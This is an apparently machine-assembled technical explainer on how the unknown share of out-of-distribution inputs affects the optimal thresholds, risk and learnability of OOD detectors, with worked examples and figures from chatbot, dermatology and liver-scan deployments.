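# The unknown share of out-of-distribution data: how it affects the training and evaluation of detectors

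## The test stream as a mixture with an unknown OOD share

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning system resembles the system's training data. It is needed because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the input belongs to none of them. Neural networks often assign such inputs to a class with high confidence. A detector used with the classifier accepts inputs that resemble the training data, called in-distribution (ID) data, and flags the rest as OOD, so that the system can decline to answer or pass the case to a person.

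Model Dermatology, a publicly available neural network, classifies photographs of skin into 184 disorders. Han, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues (2022), in *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier*, tested it on photographs that patients had taken themselves. Disorders outside the 184 appeared in 35 of 340 consecutive teledermatology images (10.3%) and in 17 of 1,282 images posted to a melanoma forum on Reddit between January 2020 and July 2021 (1.3%). The network cannot classify any of these images correctly, and their share was about eight times as high in the teledermatology set as in the Reddit set. A detector's overall error depends on this share, which its designer usually does not know.

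### The mixture and the two errors

Let P_in be the distribution that produces ID inputs and P_out the one that produces OOD inputs. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, describe the test stream as a mixture of the two:

P_test = (1 − π)·P_in + π·P_out

Here π is the OOD share, the fraction of deployment inputs that are OOD. The mixture model draws each input independently, from the OOD distribution with probability π and from the in-distribution otherwise. The detector receives the input without a label showing which distribution it came from.

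A detector can go wrong in two ways. Its ID rejection rate, R_in, is the fraction of ID inputs that it wrongly flags. Its OOD miss rate, R_out, is the fraction of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts. If every mistake costs one unit, the expected cost per input, or risk, is

R = (1 − π)·R_in + π·R_out

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses this two-way version. Fang and colleagues also penalize putting an ID input into the wrong class, so their R_in is the average loss on ID inputs from both misclassifying them and flagging them as OOD. The weighting by π is the same.

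R_in depends only on the detector and P_in, and R_out only on the detector and P_out. The share only determines how much weight each gets in the overall risk. A detector that rejects 5% of ID inputs and misses 20% of OOD inputs has a risk of 5.2% at the Reddit forum's share, 6.5% at the teledermatology share, and 15.8% at a share of 72%, which one chatbot discussed below reached. The more common mistake also changes from false alarms to misses. In 10,000 inputs, the detector makes about 490 false alarms and 26 misses at a share of 1.3%, compared with 140 false alarms and 1,440 misses at 72%.

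### Why the training data cannot reveal π

The training sample consists of n examples from P_in. If p_in is the density of that distribution, the probability density of the whole sample is

p_in(x₁)·p_in(x₂)·…·p_in(xₙ)

and π does not occur in it. The value is the same for π = 0.01 as for π = 0.7. In statistical terms the likelihood is flat in π, so no estimator can use the sample to prefer one share over another. Someone who starts with a prior belief about π, independent of what they believe about P_in, ends with exactly the same belief after seeing the data. A larger n adds more factors that also lack π. An unlabelled sample from deployment is different, because each of its factors has the form (1 − π)·p_in(x) + π·p_out(x), and this is what makes estimation possible at all, given further assumptions.

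Garov and Chaudhuri's setting is broadly equivalent to ordinary two-class learning in which someone removes all the examples of one class before the learner gets the data, so the learner can't count them to estimate their share.

An estimate of π can still come from outside the sample. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) uses teledermatology records in which 26 common conditions make up around 80% of cases and hundreds of rarer ones the remaining 20%. A developer who trains on the 26 and records how many cases were left out could start with a guess of 20%. That guess relies on the discarded records, though, and holds only while new patients resemble the old ones. It also depends on how many cases a condition needs to be included in training. Roy and colleagues required at least 100, and a stricter minimum would have made more conditions,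 and so more cases, OOD.

Fang and colleagues state that because OOD data are unavailable, nobody can obtain any information about π, which in the real world "can be any value in [0, 1)". This is best read as a worst-case assumption. The training data give no grounds for ruling out a share of 0.05 or 0.95, but that does not mean the two are equally common.

### Fixed, unknown or drifting

Theory papers treat the share in three ways, and their results do not carry over automatically from one to another.

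- π is fixed and known. Garov and Chaudhuri's main definitions assume this, although they note that it often fails in practice. The risk is then an ordinary weighted error with known weights.
- π is fixed but unknown. There is one true number, and a large enough sample from deployment might pin it down.
- π is free to vary. An estimate from last month describes last month. Fang and colleagues respond by asking for a detector that comes close to the lowest achievable risk at every hypothetical share α between 0 and 1, a demand that only some problems can meet.

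Drift looks like the realistic case for most deployed systems, though the evidence is mostly indirect. A change of users is enough to cause it, as the two groups of skin photographs show, and seasons matter too. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, followed 546 wildlife cameras, each for at least six months, and found pronounced shifts in the mix of species from one interval to the next at the same site. Some species did not appear at all in a given interval, so they would later be OOD inputs for a classifier trained only on the site's earlier images. Jeon and colleagues assume in their main experiments that the list of species at each site is known beforehand, and they do not measure an OOD share, so their study does not show how much π changes with the mix of species.

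Outside events bring in new kinds of input. A mattress retailer's chatbot received questions about delivery during the Covid lockdown, for which its developers had written no category. The 2022 mpox outbreak introduced a condition that was missing from the earlier training collections in *Optimizing skin disease diagnosis*, a 2024 paper on classifying skin images from online communities. Product changes can raise or lower π. A new product raises it by prompting questions the system cannot handle, while a developer who adds a class lowers it immediately, without any change in the users. An attacker who can send OOD inputs at will controls the share directly, so past frequencies are of little use.

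### What deployments have measured

Measured values of π are scarce. Measuring it requires hand-labeling a stretch of real inputs that were not selected for difficulty or novelty. Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2020), in *HINT3*, did this for three live chatbots, using the first messages that users sent over 15 days. In dialogue systems, OOD inputs are usually called "out of scope", meaning that no category of request (or "intent") in the system covers them. In medical imaging, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, counted the scans on which a deployed model outlined the liver badly.

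| Deployment | Period | OOD inputs | Share | What counted as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress shop chatbot (Arora and colleagues) | 15 days, published 2020 | 166 of 397 | 42% | No matching intent |
| Fitness supplements chatbot (Arora and colleagues) | 15 days, published 2020 | 539 of 991 | 54% | No matching intent |
| Online gaming chatbot (Arora and colleagues) | 15 days, published 2020 | 708 of 983 | 72% | No matching intent |
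| Teledermatology images (Han and colleagues) | Published 2022 | 35 of 340 | 10.3% | Disorder outside the 184 classes |
| Reddit melanoma forum (Han and colleagues) | January 2020 to July 2021 | 17 of 1,282 | 1.3% | Disorder outside the 184 classes |
| Liver scans, internal (Bennett and colleagues) | July to December 2024 | 13 of 400 | 3% | Outline needs major edits |
| Liver scans, external (Bennett and colleagues) | July to August 2025 | 5 of 100 | 5% | Outline needs major edits |

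The chatbot figures are the closest to a direct measurement of π in a live service, but they are uncertain. Annotators agreed on only 73% to 80% of messages, largely because the intents overlapped, and domain experts settled the conflicts. Messages that mixed languages or used a non-Latin script were counted as out of scope regardless of what they asked. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025), which uses these data as its public benchmark, reports an out-of-scope share of about 68% for the gaming chatbot, while the original counts give 72%.

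The liver failure rates depend heavily on who labels the scans. The rates in the table come from a majority vote of three readers. The most experienced radiologist among them, judging alone, would have put the rates at 10% and 12%, close to the 13% that the same radiologist found in a separate validation set. The rates also measure failure rather than novelty, since they count only scans that the model handles badly, whether familiar or not.

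Other published figures reflect how the test set was built and do not measure π. Goëau, Bonnet and Joly (2025), in *Plant identification in an open-world (LifeCLEF 2016)*, describe a test set of 8,000 pictures that users of the plant-identification app Pl@ntNet submitted in 2015, of which 3,367 (42%) belonged to unknown classes. Of those, 1,821 were the pictures that botanists had time to label, and the organisers added another 1,546 of species from outside Western Europe to fill up the set. Goëau and colleagues say that the 42% follows from this procedure and that the share in a real stream could be much higher. *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (2021) likewise fixes the share by design, designating 14 of 55 camera-trap categories as "unknown".

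What operators usually log is how often the system gave up. *Staged Linguistic Seeding* (2026) reports that two live Korean contact-centre assistants passed 3,423 of 24,126 requests and 4,724 of 50,172 requests to a human, or 14.2% and 9.4%. If a detector alone made that decision, its flag rate would be

(1 − π)·R_in + π·(1 − R_out)

A flag rate of 14.2% fits a stream with no OOD inputs and a detector that wrongly flags 14.2% of in-distribution inputs. It also fits an OOD share of 14.2% with a perfect detector, or a much higher share with a detector that misses most OOD inputs. Without both error rates, we cannot calculate the OOD share π from the log.

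Hand-counted OOD shares range from about 1% to 72%. They differ by 30 percentage points even among three chatbots with the same collection procedure. The sample is small and mixed, but a single default value seems hard to defend on this evidence.

### Two proportions that are not π

P_in is itself a mixture of the ID classes, with weights that add up to one, and P_out is a mixture of whatever sources supply the OOD inputs. Either set of weights can change while π stays the same.

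Imbalance among the ID classes is the better studied of the two. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (2024) finds that a detector's mistakes, both the ID inputs it rejects and the OOD inputs it accepts, follow the class frequencies in the training data, while its correct decisions hardly do. The class mix also differs between settings. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* reports more skin infections, and fewer cases of acne, eczema and psoriasis, among cases from new patients and clinicians than in the data used to build the model. Such a shift can change R_in even if the number of patients with a disorder outside the list does not rise.

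R_out depends on the mix of inputs within the OOD data. The unknown pictures from Pl@ntNet included hands, food, mushrooms and artificial plants, under 144 new tags, as well as real plants from other continents. Roy and colleagues separate "far" OOD data, such as images that do not show skin, from the harder "near" kind, such as an unseen skin disease. Suppose a detector misses 5% of far inputs and 40% of near ones. With equal amounts of each, its OOD miss rate is 22.5%. If nine in ten OOD inputs are near, the rate is 36.5%, so the risk rises even though π is unchanged. In *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) call a setting "stationary" when the OOD distribution is the same in training and at test time. This definition concerns P_out, so it does not by itself imply that the share of OOD data is constant.

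### Notation differs between papers

Papers on this topic use the same letters and phrases for different, sometimes opposite, quantities. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) uses ε for the OOD share. Some papers use π for the ID fraction, so their π corresponds to 1 − π in formulas where π is the OOD share.

| Work | Symbol for the OOD share | Symbol that invites confusion |
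|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | π^out, the "class-prior probability" | α is a hypothetical share |
| Garov and Chaudhuri | α, the "OOD probability" | α is the true share |
| Katz-Samuels and colleagues | π, in unlabelled deployment data | α is the highest ID rejection rate allowed |
| *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* | ε | β is a cut-off on the estimated probability of being ID |

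"Class prior" is ambiguous as well. In *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) it means the frequency of each ID class, while Fang and colleagues use it for the OOD share. The meaning of "false positive" depends on which outcome an author treats as positive. For Katz-Samuels and colleagues, the false positive rate is the OOD miss rate, the fraction of OOD inputs that the detector accepts. Bennett and colleagues treat failures as the positive class, so a false positive in their study is a good scan that the detector flags.

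## How the OOD share moves the best accept-or-reject decision

The best possible detector is easiest to derive when the ID density p_in, the OOD density p_out and the OOD share π are all known. The resulting rule depends on π, so a designer who knows both densities exactly but not the share still can't tell which inputs to flag, unless the densities don't overlap.

### The lowest-risk threshold

Take any input x. In the test stream, ID inputs like x turn up with density (1 − π)·p_in(x) and OOD inputs like it with density π·p_out(x). A detector that flags x is wrong about the first group, and a detector that accepts x is wrong about the second. The risk adds up one of these two quantities for every x, and the decision at one input has no effect on the cost at any other. The lowest total therefore comes from choosing the smaller quantity each time, which means flagging x when

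π·p_out(x) > (1 − π)·p_in(x)

Let g(x) = p_out(x)/p_in(x) be the likelihood ratio, the number of times more common x is among OOD inputs than among ID inputs. Dividing both sides by π·p_in(x) gives the rule

flag x when g(x) > (1 − π)/π

Garov and Chaudhuri use the same rule, in their own notation, as the lowest-risk detector. The rule flags x when x is more likely than not to be OOD. With equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, the cutoff is 1. If one input in a hundred is OOD, the cutoff is 99, so the detector should flag only inputs at least 99 times as common among OOD data as among ID data.

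The share π sets the cutoff but does not appear in g, so two designers who disagree about π would still rank inputs from least to most suspicious in the same order.

The choice of cutoff matters only if some inputs can come from both the ID and OOD distributions. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) also defines the risk of OOD detection with an unknown mixing proportion, but it assumes that ID and OOD inputs lie in different parts of the input space. Under that assumption, g is either zero or infinite, so every positive, finite cutoff gives the same decisions.

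### An example with two bell curves

Suppose a detector computes one number for each input. For ID inputs this score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and for OOD inputs it follows N(2,1). The squared terms in the two densities cancel, which leaves g(s) = exp(2s − 2). Setting this equal to (1 − π)/π and taking logarithms gives the best threshold on the score:

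t = 1 + ½·ln((1 − π)/π)

The table applies this formula at four OOD shares, including the 10.3% for teledermatology and 72% for the gaming chatbot from the previous section. The last two columns give the detector's risk if its threshold stays at the value set for a share of 50% or 1%.

| OOD share | Best threshold | ID rejection rate | OOD miss rate | Lowest risk | Risk with threshold 1 | Risk with threshold 3.30 |
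|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.30 | 0.05% | 90.3% | 0.95% | 15.9% | 0.95% |
| 10.3% | 2.08 | 1.9% | 53.3% | 7.2% | 15.9% | 9.3% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 45.2% |
| 72% | 0.53 | 29.9% | 7.0% | 13.4% | 15.9% | 65.0% |

When 1% of inputs are OOD, the best detector is barely better than accepting everything. It misses about 90% of OOD inputs and lowers the risk only from 0.01 to 0.0095, or from 100 mistakes per 10,000 inputs to about 95. OOD inputs are so rare at this share that almost any threshold low enough to catch most of them causes more false alarms than it prevents misses.

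Assuming an OOD share that is too high or too low can cause many avoidable mistakes. If the designer assumes 50% and the true share is 1%, the detector makes about 1,587 mistakes per 10,000 inputs, nearly all of them false alarms. This is almost 17 times the achievable minimum and about 16 times as many as with no detector. If the designer assumes 1% and the true share is 50%, the detector makes about 4,516 mistakes, nearly all of them misses, when the achievable minimum is 1,587. The risk at threshold 1 is 15.9% for every share because the two error rates are equal there, so their weighting by π has no effect.

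Smaller errors in π raise the risk much less, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the odds. A designer who assumes 2% when the true share is 1% sets the threshold at 2.95 and gets a risk of 0.0099, only 4% above the minimum. Assuming 10% instead gives a risk of 0.023, well over twice the minimum and worse than accepting everything. For a detector like this one, knowing π to within a factor of two would be enough.

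The damage also depends on how far apart the ID and OOD score distributions are. If the OOD scores followed N(4,1) instead, the best threshold at an OOD share of 50% would be 2. Using that threshold at a share of 1% would give a risk of 2.3%, about eight times the 0.28% achievable with the best threshold for that share. The avoidable loss would still be only about 2 percentage points, down from 15.

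In this second case, the threshold depends on the OOD mean as well as π, which limits the formula's practical use. Most detectors output a score that isn't calibrated as a likelihood ratio, and for such a score π alone does not determine the cutoff. To set it, a designer who knows that π is exactly 1% still needs some knowledge of what the OOD inputs look like.

### Costs and shares are interchangeable

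A detector that misses 90% of OOD inputs would be unacceptable in a clinic, and the reason is that the two mistakes do not cost the same there. Let c_in be the cost of flagging an ID input and c_out the cost of accepting an OOD input. The expected cost per input is then

(1 − π)·c_in·R_in + π·c_out·R_out

and the same input-by-input comparison gives the rule

flag x when (c_out/c_in)·[π/(1 − π)]·g(x) > 1

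The best decision depends on the costs and the share only through the product of the cost ratio and the odds π/(1 − π). Suppose a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm and 1% of inputs are OOD. The product is 99 × 1/99 = 1, the same as with equal costs and a share of 50%, so the best threshold in the two-Gaussian example is again 1. If a miss costs only ten times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold at a share of 1% is 2.15, and the detector catches about 44% of OOD inputs, up from 10% with equal costs.

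This equivalence is well established for two-class problems. *Cost-Sensitive Support Vector Machines* (2012) weights each error rate by the product of a class frequency and a cost, and notes that each choice of the two products corresponds to one optimal point on the classifier's ROC curve. For a detector, that curve plots the fraction of OOD inputs caught against the fraction of ID inputs flagged as the threshold moves. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* draws straight lines of equal expected cost on the same graph, with a slope set by the class frequencies and costs. For OOD detection with equal costs and a share of 1%, the slope is 99, so flagging one more percentage point of ID inputs lowers the expected cost only if it catches more than 99 additional percentage points of OOD inputs. At a share of 50%, the slope is 1. The best threshold is where the curve touches the most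 favorable line, and a change in π changes the slope of all the lines.

An unknown share therefore harms the decision as much as an unknown cost. The shares counted in the previous section range from 1.3% to 72%, and the odds at those two extremes differ by a factor of about 195. A designer who knows the costs exactly but knows only that π lies in that range is as uncertain about where to set the threshold as one who knows π exactly but knows only that a miss costs between 1 and about 195 times as much as a false alarm.

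The equivalence has two limits. First, it holds for the decision but not for the expected cost. With a share of 1% and misses 99 times as costly as false alarms, the expected cost at threshold 1 is 0.31 false-alarm units per input, compared with 0.16 for equal costs and a share of 50%, although the detector flags exactly the same scores. Second, an organization can decide how much a missed disease matters relative to an unnecessary referral, and the answer should hold for a while, but it cannot decide what fraction of next month's inputs will be OOD.

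### Adding the classifier

So far, we have used the detector only to separate ID from OOD inputs. When a classifier handles the accepted inputs, a good rule should also reject ID inputs that the classifier is likely to misclassify.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, worked out the best rule for this combined task when the designer can assign a loss to every outcome. An ID input that the system classifies incurs an ordinary classification loss, such as 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. The other three losses are ε₁ for flagging an ID input, ε₂ for assigning a class to an OOD input, and ε₃ for correctly flagging an OOD input. ε₃ can be above zero, because handling a correctly flagged input still takes someone's time, but it must be smaller than ε₂.

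The rule also uses the conditional risk r(x), the expected loss from assigning x to its best class, given that x is ID. If every wrong class has a loss of 1, r(x) is one minus the probability of the most likely class. An input that is equally likely to be eczema or psoriasis then has r(x) = 0.5.

The derivation again compares two costs at each x:

- Flagging costs (1 − π)·p_in(x)·ε₁ + π·p_out(x)·ε₃.
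- Classifying costs (1 − π)·p_in(x)·r(x) + π·p_out(x)·ε₂.

Flagging is better when the second line is larger. Subtracting one from the other and dividing by (1 − π)·p_in(x) gives Theorem 1 of Franc and colleagues: the system should flag x when

r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃)·[π/(1 − π)]·g(x) > ε₁

and should otherwise assign the class that the best ID classifier would choose. If the two sides are equal, either decision is optimal. The share has no bearing on which class to assign, since an OOD input costs ε₂ whatever class it receives.

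Both simpler problems are special cases. With π = 0, the second term vanishes and the system flags inputs whose conditional risk exceeds ε₁, the standard rule for a classifier that may abstain. If the classifier makes no errors, r(x) is zero everywhere and the condition becomes a cutoff on g(x), as in pure detection. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule of the same form that includes the share in two cost constants.

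Franc and colleagues admit that the costs are hard to set in practice, because the classification loss and the three other costs often have different physical units. For example, a system that estimates a person's age from a photograph might measure its errors in years and its referrals in staff time. For such cases, they also propose models that replace the costs with limits on error rates. One of these models does not need π.

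### The share now changes the ranking

In pure detection, π changes the cutoff but not how inputs are ranked. In the combined rule, π multiplies one of two terms, so it can change the ranking.

Franc and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial problem in which inputs are single numbers. The three ID classes have normal distributions with means −1, 1 and 3, each with variance 1, and make up 30%, 30% and 40% of ID inputs. The OOD inputs form a narrow cluster with variance 0.2, centred at 3, the mean of the third class.

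Consider the inputs x = 0 and x = 3. The first lies halfway between two classes, so the classifier can do little better than toss a coin, but OOD inputs almost never fall there. The second is at the center of the third class, where the classifier is right about 91% of the time if the input is ID. It is also where OOD inputs are most common. With ε₂ − ε₃ = 1, the scores on the left-hand side of the rule are:

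| Input | Conditional risk | Likelihood ratio | Score at π = 1% | Score at π = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.51 | about 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| x = 3 | 0.09 | 5.07 | 0.14 | 1.78 |

At an OOD share of 1%, the best system flags x = 0 and classifies x = 3 for any ε₁ between 0.14 and 0.51. At a share of 25%, it flags x = 3 and classifies x = 0 for any ε₁ between 0.51 and 1.78. The order in which the two inputs are flagged reverses at a share of about 7.5%. No single fixed score can produce both decisions, whatever threshold the designer chooses, because x = 0 must score higher than x = 3 at the 1% share and lower at the 25% share.

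Although the ranking flips, every score stays the same or rises as π grows, because g(x) is never negative. With fixed costs, an input that the system flags at 1% is therefore also flagged at 25%. The ranking matters when something other than ε₁ limits how much the system can flag. Suppose a reviewer has time for one of these two inputs, and every mistake left to the machine counts as a loss of 1, including any class assigned to an OOD input. At a share of 1%, the expected loss from leaving x = 0 to the machine is 0.51, against 0.14 for x = 3, so the reviewer should take x = 0. At 25%, the losses are 0.51 and 0.66, so the reviewer should take x = 3.

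This makes an unknown share harder to handle than in pure detection, where a developer could ship a good score and leave the operator to adjust the threshold later. Here the operator would need both r(x) and g(x) to recombine them whenever π changes, because a detector that outputs only one number has already fixed the balance between them.

Franc and colleagues tested several ways of balancing conditional risk against the likelihood ratio on the same artificial problem, with π = 0.25. They required each method to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs, then measured the classification error on the accepted ID inputs. Ranking by the likelihood ratio alone gave an error of 15.7%. Adding the two terms gave 14.3% with a fixed multiplier of 0.2 on the likelihood ratio, and 13.3% with a tuned multiplier. Ranking by conditional risk alone could not meet both limits.

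The gain on real images was smaller. One test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, as ID data and the related CIFAR-100 as OOD data. Among accepted ID inputs, the error was 0.665% for a score based on distance to the nearest training examples, 0.676% for one based on the classifier's confidence, and 0.652% for the two combined. Under all three scores, the classifier made few mistakes on the inputs it accepted, so a better ranking could remove only a few. The flip probably matters most where the ID classes are hard to tell apart, as many skin disorders are.

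### Detecting first and classifying second

A detector and a classifier that run in sequence can each be optimal at their own task without being optimal together. Garov and Chaudhuri give a small example with two equally common ID classes and an OOD share of 0.4. Inputs from both classes and OOD inputs are all uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so an input's value gives no information about its source. Flagging an ID input, putting an ID input in the wrong class, and assigning a class to an OOD input each incur a loss of 1.

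The best detector compares 0.6 for ID with 0.4 for OOD and accepts everything. The classifier then has to guess between two indistinguishable classes, so it gets half of the ID inputs right, or 0.3 of the total, and the risk is 0.7. Flagging everything would be wrong only for the ID inputs, which gives a risk of 0.6, the lowest any rule can achieve. The detector compares OOD with the two ID classes combined, but the system can predict only one of them for each input, so it should compare 0.4 for OOD with 0.3 for either class.

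The combined rule correctly flags this input. With r(x) = 0.5, g(x) = 1 and odds of 0.4/0.6, the score is 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17, which exceeds ε₁ = 1. Detection on its own leaves r(x) out of the inequality, so its score is only 0.67 and it accepts the input. Since r(x) is never negative, a detector that works this way, with the same costs, accepts every input that the combined rule accepts, plus some that it should have flagged.

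Whether the sequence fails depends on the share π. In this example, the detector accepts everything up to π = 1/2, whereas the combined rule starts flagging everything at π = 1/3. The two agree outside that interval, but inside it the sequence's average loss per input is higher by (3π − 1)/2, which is 0.1 at π = 0.4 and approaches 0.25 as π nears 1/2. With ten indistinguishable classes instead of two, the interval would run from 1/11 (about 9%) to 1/2. A designer who does not know π cannot tell whether a deployment falls inside the interval.

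The example is extreme because the classes overlap completely. The conditional risk is 0.5 for every input, so lowering the detector's cutoff by the right amount would reproduce the best decisions. In the three-class problem above, the conditional risk r(x) varies between inputs, so changing the cutoff is not enough.

The failure requires overlap between ID and OOD inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that if the two do not overlap, running a successful detection learner and a successful classification learner one after the other gets as close as desired to the lowest possible risk, given enough training data.

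## When one detector can be best at every OOD share

A designer who has only ID training data must choose a detector without knowing π. This does no harm if the same detector is best at every share. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, worked out conditions for this, and Fang and colleagues extended the results in 2024. The conditions are severe for plain accept-or-reject detection, where in most cases one detector is best at every share only if it makes practically no errors.

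### Ordinary and strong learnability

Fang and colleagues define a domain as an ID distribution, an OOD distribution and an OOD share. A domain space is a collection of domains that the learner might face. The learner is given this collection, but not the specific domain it will face. It receives a sample S of n ID examples and must choose a detector from a fixed class H, such as all the detectors that a given neural network can represent.

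OOD detection is learnable under risk in a domain space if there is an algorithm A and a sequence ε(n), shrinking to zero as n grows, such that for every domain in the space

E[R(A(S))] − inf R(h) ≤ ε(n)

The expectation is over random samples, and the infimum is the lowest risk that detectors h in H can reach or approach. Because learnability is defined relative to this infimum, a problem can be learnable even if the infimum is 20%.

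The risk R in this definition uses the true share π. The strong version replaces π with a hypothetical share α, which gives the risk R^α(h), and requires

E[R^α(A(S))] − inf R^α(h) ≤ ε(n) for every α from 0 to 1

The algorithm has to output one detector that is close to the best at every α, so it isn't enough for H to contain a good detector for each α.

Theorem 1 in the 2024 paper proves that the two definitions are equivalent in what Fang and colleagues call a prior-unknown space. If such a space contains a domain, it also contains every domain that mixes the same two distributions at another share, from 0 up to but not including 1. Ordinary learnability must hold for each of these domains, and the ID sample has the same distribution in all of them, so one algorithm with one sequence ε(n) must be near-best at every α below 1. The case α = 1 follows by letting α approach 1. Conversely, an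 algorithm that is near-best at every α is near-best at the true share.

So the demand for success at every share adds nothing to the ordinary definition once the domain space leaves the share open. (Fang and colleagues define a parallel notion for AUROC, which does not involve α.)

### Why the lowest risk must be a straight line

Let L(α) be the lowest achievable risk at share α. Then L(0) is the lowest achievable R_in and L(1) the lowest achievable R_out. The linear condition requires

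L(α) = (1 − α)·L(0) + α·L(1)

for every α, which means that the graph of L is the straight line joining its two ends. Theorem 2 in the 2024 paper concerns a single ID distribution and a single OOD distribution, mixed at every possible share. In that domain space, OOD detection is learnable if and only if the linear condition holds.

The argument that learnability forces a straight line takes five steps:

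1. The risk of any one detector is a straight line in α, running from its R_in at α = 0 to its R_out at α = 1.
2. L takes the lowest of all these lines at each α, which makes it concave. It can bulge above the line joining its ends but never dip below it.
3. A learner that cannot see α behaves the same way whatever α is, so its expected risk is also a straight line in α.
4. If the learner is near-best at every share, its line ends within ε(n) of L(0) and of L(1). In between, it therefore stays within ε(n) of the line joining them.
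5. The learner's risk can never be lower than L(α). As ε(n) shrinks to zero, this leaves no room for a bulge, and L must be straight.

For the converse, suppose L is straight and a detector's risk at α = 1/2 is within ε of L(1/2). Its excess risk there is the average of its excesses at α = 0 and α = 1. Neither can be negative, so each is at most 2ε, and the detector is within 2ε of the best at every share. The learner can output such detectors with smaller ε as n grows.

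This learner doesn't use its data and doesn't need to, because the domain space contains only one ID distribution and one OOD distribution, and both are in effect built into the learner. When the linear condition fails, the cause therefore cannot be a small sample or a lack of information about the OOD inputs. Theorem 2 thus isolates the effect of the unknown share.

To motivate the condition, Fang and colleagues' 2022 paper plotted the risk of an energy-based detector, which computes its score from a classifier's outputs, against α. The plots were straight lines with 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000 training examples, as step 3 requires. The lowest achievable risk was also a straight line when ID and OOD data did not overlap, but it was bent when they did, so no straight line could match it.

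### A two-point example

Suppose there are only two possible inputs, *a* and *b*. An ID input is *a* with probability 0.9 and *b* with probability 0.1, and an OOD input is always *b*. The detector should accept *a*, which is never OOD, so we only need to decide what it should do with *b*.

Accepting b makes no mistakes on ID inputs and misses every OOD input, so its risk is α. Flagging b catches every OOD input but rejects a tenth of ID inputs, so its risk is 0.1·(1 − α). Accepting b is therefore better when α is below 1/11, or about 9.1%, and flagging b is better above that share.

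| Share α | Accept b | Flag b | Flag b with probability 10/11 | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 1.3% | 0.013 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.013 |
| 9.1% | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 10.3% | 0.103 | 0.090 | 0.091 | 0.090 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.091 | 0.050 |
| 72% | 0.720 | 0.028 | 0.091 | 0.028 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.091 | 0 |

The lowest risk is zero at OOD shares of 0 and 1 and positive at every share in between, so it is not a straight line and the problem is not learnable. The shares for the Reddit forum (1.3%) and the teledermatology images (10.3%) fall on opposite sides of the crossing point, so a designer serving both would need to flag b for one and accept it for the other.

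A detector can reduce its worst-case excess risk by randomizing its decision on b. If it flags b with probability q, its excess risk is 0.1q at α = 0 and 1 − q at α = 1. The larger of the two is smallest at q = 10/11, where both equal 1/11. No amount of training data lowers this minimum, because only α is unknown.

### What overlap rules out

The same thing happens whenever ID and OOD data overlap and each kind of error can be avoided separately. In plain detection, a detector that accepts everything has R_in = 0, and one that flags everything has R_out = 0. If both detectors are available, L(0) = L(1) = 0, so the linear condition holds only if the lowest risk is zero at every share.

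Overlap makes that impossible. Even the lowest-risk rule from the previous section pays the smaller of the two costs at each input, so the risk of any detector is at least

∫ min{(1 − α)·p_in(x), α·p_out(x)} dx

which is positive for every α strictly between 0 and 1. In the two-point example the integral becomes a sum with one nonzero term, the smaller of 0.1·(1 − α) and α, and this is the last column of the table. Lemma 1 of the 2024 paper states the general result: if a prior-unknown space contains even one domain with overlap in which R_in and R_out can each be brought to zero separately, OOD detection is not learnable in that space.

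Theorem 4, an impossibility result for unrestricted distributions, follows from Lemma 1. Suppose a class H contains one detector that accepts some input x and another that flags it. Let every ID input be x, with the label that the accepting detector assigns, and let every OOD input also be x. The accepting detector then has R_in = 0 and the flagging detector has R_out = 0, but ID and OOD inputs are identical, so Lemma 1 applies. Ordinary supervised learning has guarantees that hold for every distribution when the class of classifiers is suitable, but OOD detection can have no such guarantee unless all detectors in H make the same accept-or-flag decisions.

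Fang and colleagues also show that with a single ID class and detectors built from standard fully connected networks, any overlap between ID and OOD data prevents learning in a prior-unknown space. They conjecture that there could be exceptions with several ID classes, because R_in cannot reach zero if those classes overlap each other.

Changing the two-point example gives such an exception, at least when the ID and OOD distributions are fixed. Let ID inputs at b belong to two classes with equal probability, so that any guess is wrong half the time. A wrong class and a missed OOD input each have a loss of 1, while flagging an ID input has a loss of only 0.3. Flagging b then has a lower expected loss than guessing at every OOD share, including zero. The lowest risk is 0.03·(1 − α), a straight line despite the overlap. The exception depends on the low loss for flagging. If flagging an ID input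 has the same loss as misclassifying it, guessing a class is always better at α = 0, because the guess is sometimes right.

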